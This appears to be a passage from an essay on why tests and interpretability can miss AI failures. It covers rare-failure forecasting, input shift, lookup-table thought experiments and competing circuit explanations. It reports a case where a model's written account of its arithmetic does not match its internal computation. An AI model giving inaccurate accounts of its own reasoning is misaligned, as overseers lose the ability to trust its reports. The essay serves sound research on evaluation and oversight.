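The last column shows what a repeated-input test would measure. The column before it matters to anyone who can try again. An attacker whose model succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody stops him after a failure. Trying again doesn't help if the model never solves the task.

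"Always" and "never" are also stronger words than the data support. METR typically runs each model about eight times on each task, so a model that has solved a task every time could still fail it up to about 31% of the time.

The curve that METR fits can also produce odd results. METR took the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The estimated horizon therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the model's outputs.

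### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer usually cares most about outputs that almost never occur. By the 3/n rule of thumb for identical responses, even a thousand clean runs can't exclude 3,000 failures in a million requests. The same rule explains why METR (2026) estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, since 3/300 is 1%. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, or no model would seem to reach 99%.

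Testers can learn more from a test by recording how close each output came to being a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a model's response to it will show a particular bad behaviour. They can sample many responses to the same query and count how many show the behaviour, or calculate the probability of one specific response directly from the model's scores. The scores let them detect a one-in-a-million risk without waiting for it to happen.

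Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain a more dangerous one. Jones and colleagues forecast how fast the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. According to extreme value theory, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

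With natural logarithms, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it halves each time:

| Number of queries | −log p for the most dangerous query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | About 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | About 1 in 7 |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong, but a model that handled 100,000 would receive a query that produces the bad output in about one of every seven tries. Risk can also build up without any single dangerous query. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 86%.

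To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of queries and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

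A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts are much more informative than a count of zero failures. Most of them concerned the probability of one particular harmful response, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They never extended a forecast by more than a factor of a thousand, whereas a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day.

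### Inputs nobody tried

Jones and colleagues took their small and large samples from the same source, and they say they did not study what happens when the source changes. Both the rule of thumb and their straight line depend on the source staying the same. Clean results put an upper limit on a machine's failure rate for inputs like the ones in the test, but that limit may not hold for other inputs.

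For example, suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to every request in a certain language, and one test request in 10,000 is in that language. About 90% of the time, a thousand test requests will produce no dangerous answers. If the company then sells the model where people speak that language, the model will fail constantly. These failures don't happen by chance, so repeating the same thousand requests would never have revealed them. The replies of Turing's program were likewise repeatable but unpredictable.

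Tests of AI models show how much a change of input can matter. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

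To extend a result to new inputs, we need a reason to think that the machine handles them the same way as the old ones. If a pocket calculator has added a thousand pairs of numbers correctly, we can infer that it will probably add the next pair correctly, because we know that its circuits apply one procedure to all pairs. If nobody designed the machine step by step, we have to find out whether it has such a procedure.

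### The same outputs from different insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far, finds a stored one that begins the same way, and prints the next line. It could hold an hour's conversation as well as an intelligent person. But Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it.

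The argument still holds if the table includes chance. The machine could store several suitable replies at each point and draw one with the probabilities a language model would use, so that its outputs match the model's exactly. Whether a mechanism is random and whether it reasons are therefore separate questions, and an observer may be unable to answer either from the outputs.

In practice, the table would be too large to build. If a person can say any of 1,000 sensible things in each of 20 turns, the table needs 10⁶⁰ entries for the last turn alone, and the whole Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So a machine of ordinary size that converses well on any subject can't be storing every conversation and must exploit some of the patterns in them. But an observer can't tell from this which patterns it exploits, or whether it handles them all in the same way.

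*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks whose outputs match completely. Each network draws a picture of a skull by taking each point's position and distance from the centre and giving its colour. The picture shows the network's entire behaviour, so there are no untested points where the two could differ.

One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other network to copy the final image, using the standard method, stochastic gradient descent. This method adjusts a network's connections in many small steps to reduce its errors. Chance plays a part in the training, but the finished network is deterministic. The researchers also rearranged the bred network into the same kind of layers as the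 trained one, without changing what it computes.

Each unit inside such a network also has a value at every point, so the researchers could display every unit as a picture. The bred network built the skull from orderly, reused parts. The trained network had what they call a fractured entangled representation, in which several disconnected pieces do what one could do, and pieces that should be independent affect each other.

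Two networks can draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One might use a unit that calculates e^(−x²), where x is the distance to the right of the centre. This unit has the same value at 3 and at −3, so the network can use it to draw both halves of the face at once. The other network might learn the left and right halves separately. If someone changes one connection, both eyes may change in the first network, but only one eye in the second. Kumar and colleagues varied their networks' connections in this way and found that the more orderly networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture.

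The two networks therefore look equivalent only to an observer who doesn't alter them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything one observes and still differ when one intervenes. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that disorderly internal structure could also make large models worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar material, but a network that draws one skull is weak evidence about a language model.

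### Asking the machine how it did it

Asking a language model how it reached an answer is not always a reliable way to find out, though it seems an easier one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and describes a case where asking fails. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimates the answer's rough size and another works out its last digit, rather than working through the columns as children learn to at school. The paper describes one component that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

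When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model hadn't done this, although the method is correct and is how people usually explain addition in writing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a similar mismatch in a harder calculation, where the model reached the final number first and then produced steps that led to it.

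A model produces an explanation by sampling tokens, as it does any other output. The explanation may be accurate, but it has to be checked. An observer would expect a machine that used a correct method to give a correct answer and then describe that method, so Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the model to discover that its explanation didn't match how it got the answer.

### Many explanations of one small network

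Looking inside can still leave more than one explanation standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could examine its possible explanations by brute force. It had two hidden layers of three units each, and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. One can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways, such as

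(A or B) and not (A and B),

or

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The researchers wanted to know which of these formulas the network uses and where it computes each part. They tried the two main strategies from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret the circuit's units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

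Others start with a formula and look for places in the network that behave like its parts. To test a match, they change the state of those places and check whether the output changes as it should under the formula. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every such test, including some for each formula.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula-first one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

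These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same formula and only place it in different parts of the network. Several circuits can also be present at once. A lamp with two batteries connected side by side shines with either one removed, so each battery alone is enough to explain the light, even though the lamp has both. The 85 sufficient circuits may likewise partly reflect redundancy in the network. Redundancy doesn't explain the two different formulas, though, each of which passed every intervention test.

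The researchers also knew every connection in the network and could calculate exactly what it would do with any input, so the mechanism was never in doubt at the level of individual units. But the evidence did not show which shorter description of the mechanism was correct, and a psychologist who asks how a person adds two numbers wants that kind of description.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters. One answer is that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it, so several may be equally good. They mention an earlier dispute that ended with a similar answer. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's inner states can activate pathways that it doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of how it works. Wu and colleagues replied the following year that, among other things, explanations found by their method still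 allowed people to predict and control the network.

This reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to control the network on familiar inputs. It is less helpful for predicting how the network will behave on new inputs, where two explanations that have agreed on every test so far may differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's inner states, including those it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

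They acknowledge that their networks are toys, and that the problem might be smaller in a large language model trained on a vast range of text. The number of explanations dropped when a network had more functions to compute, which somewhat supports this. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.
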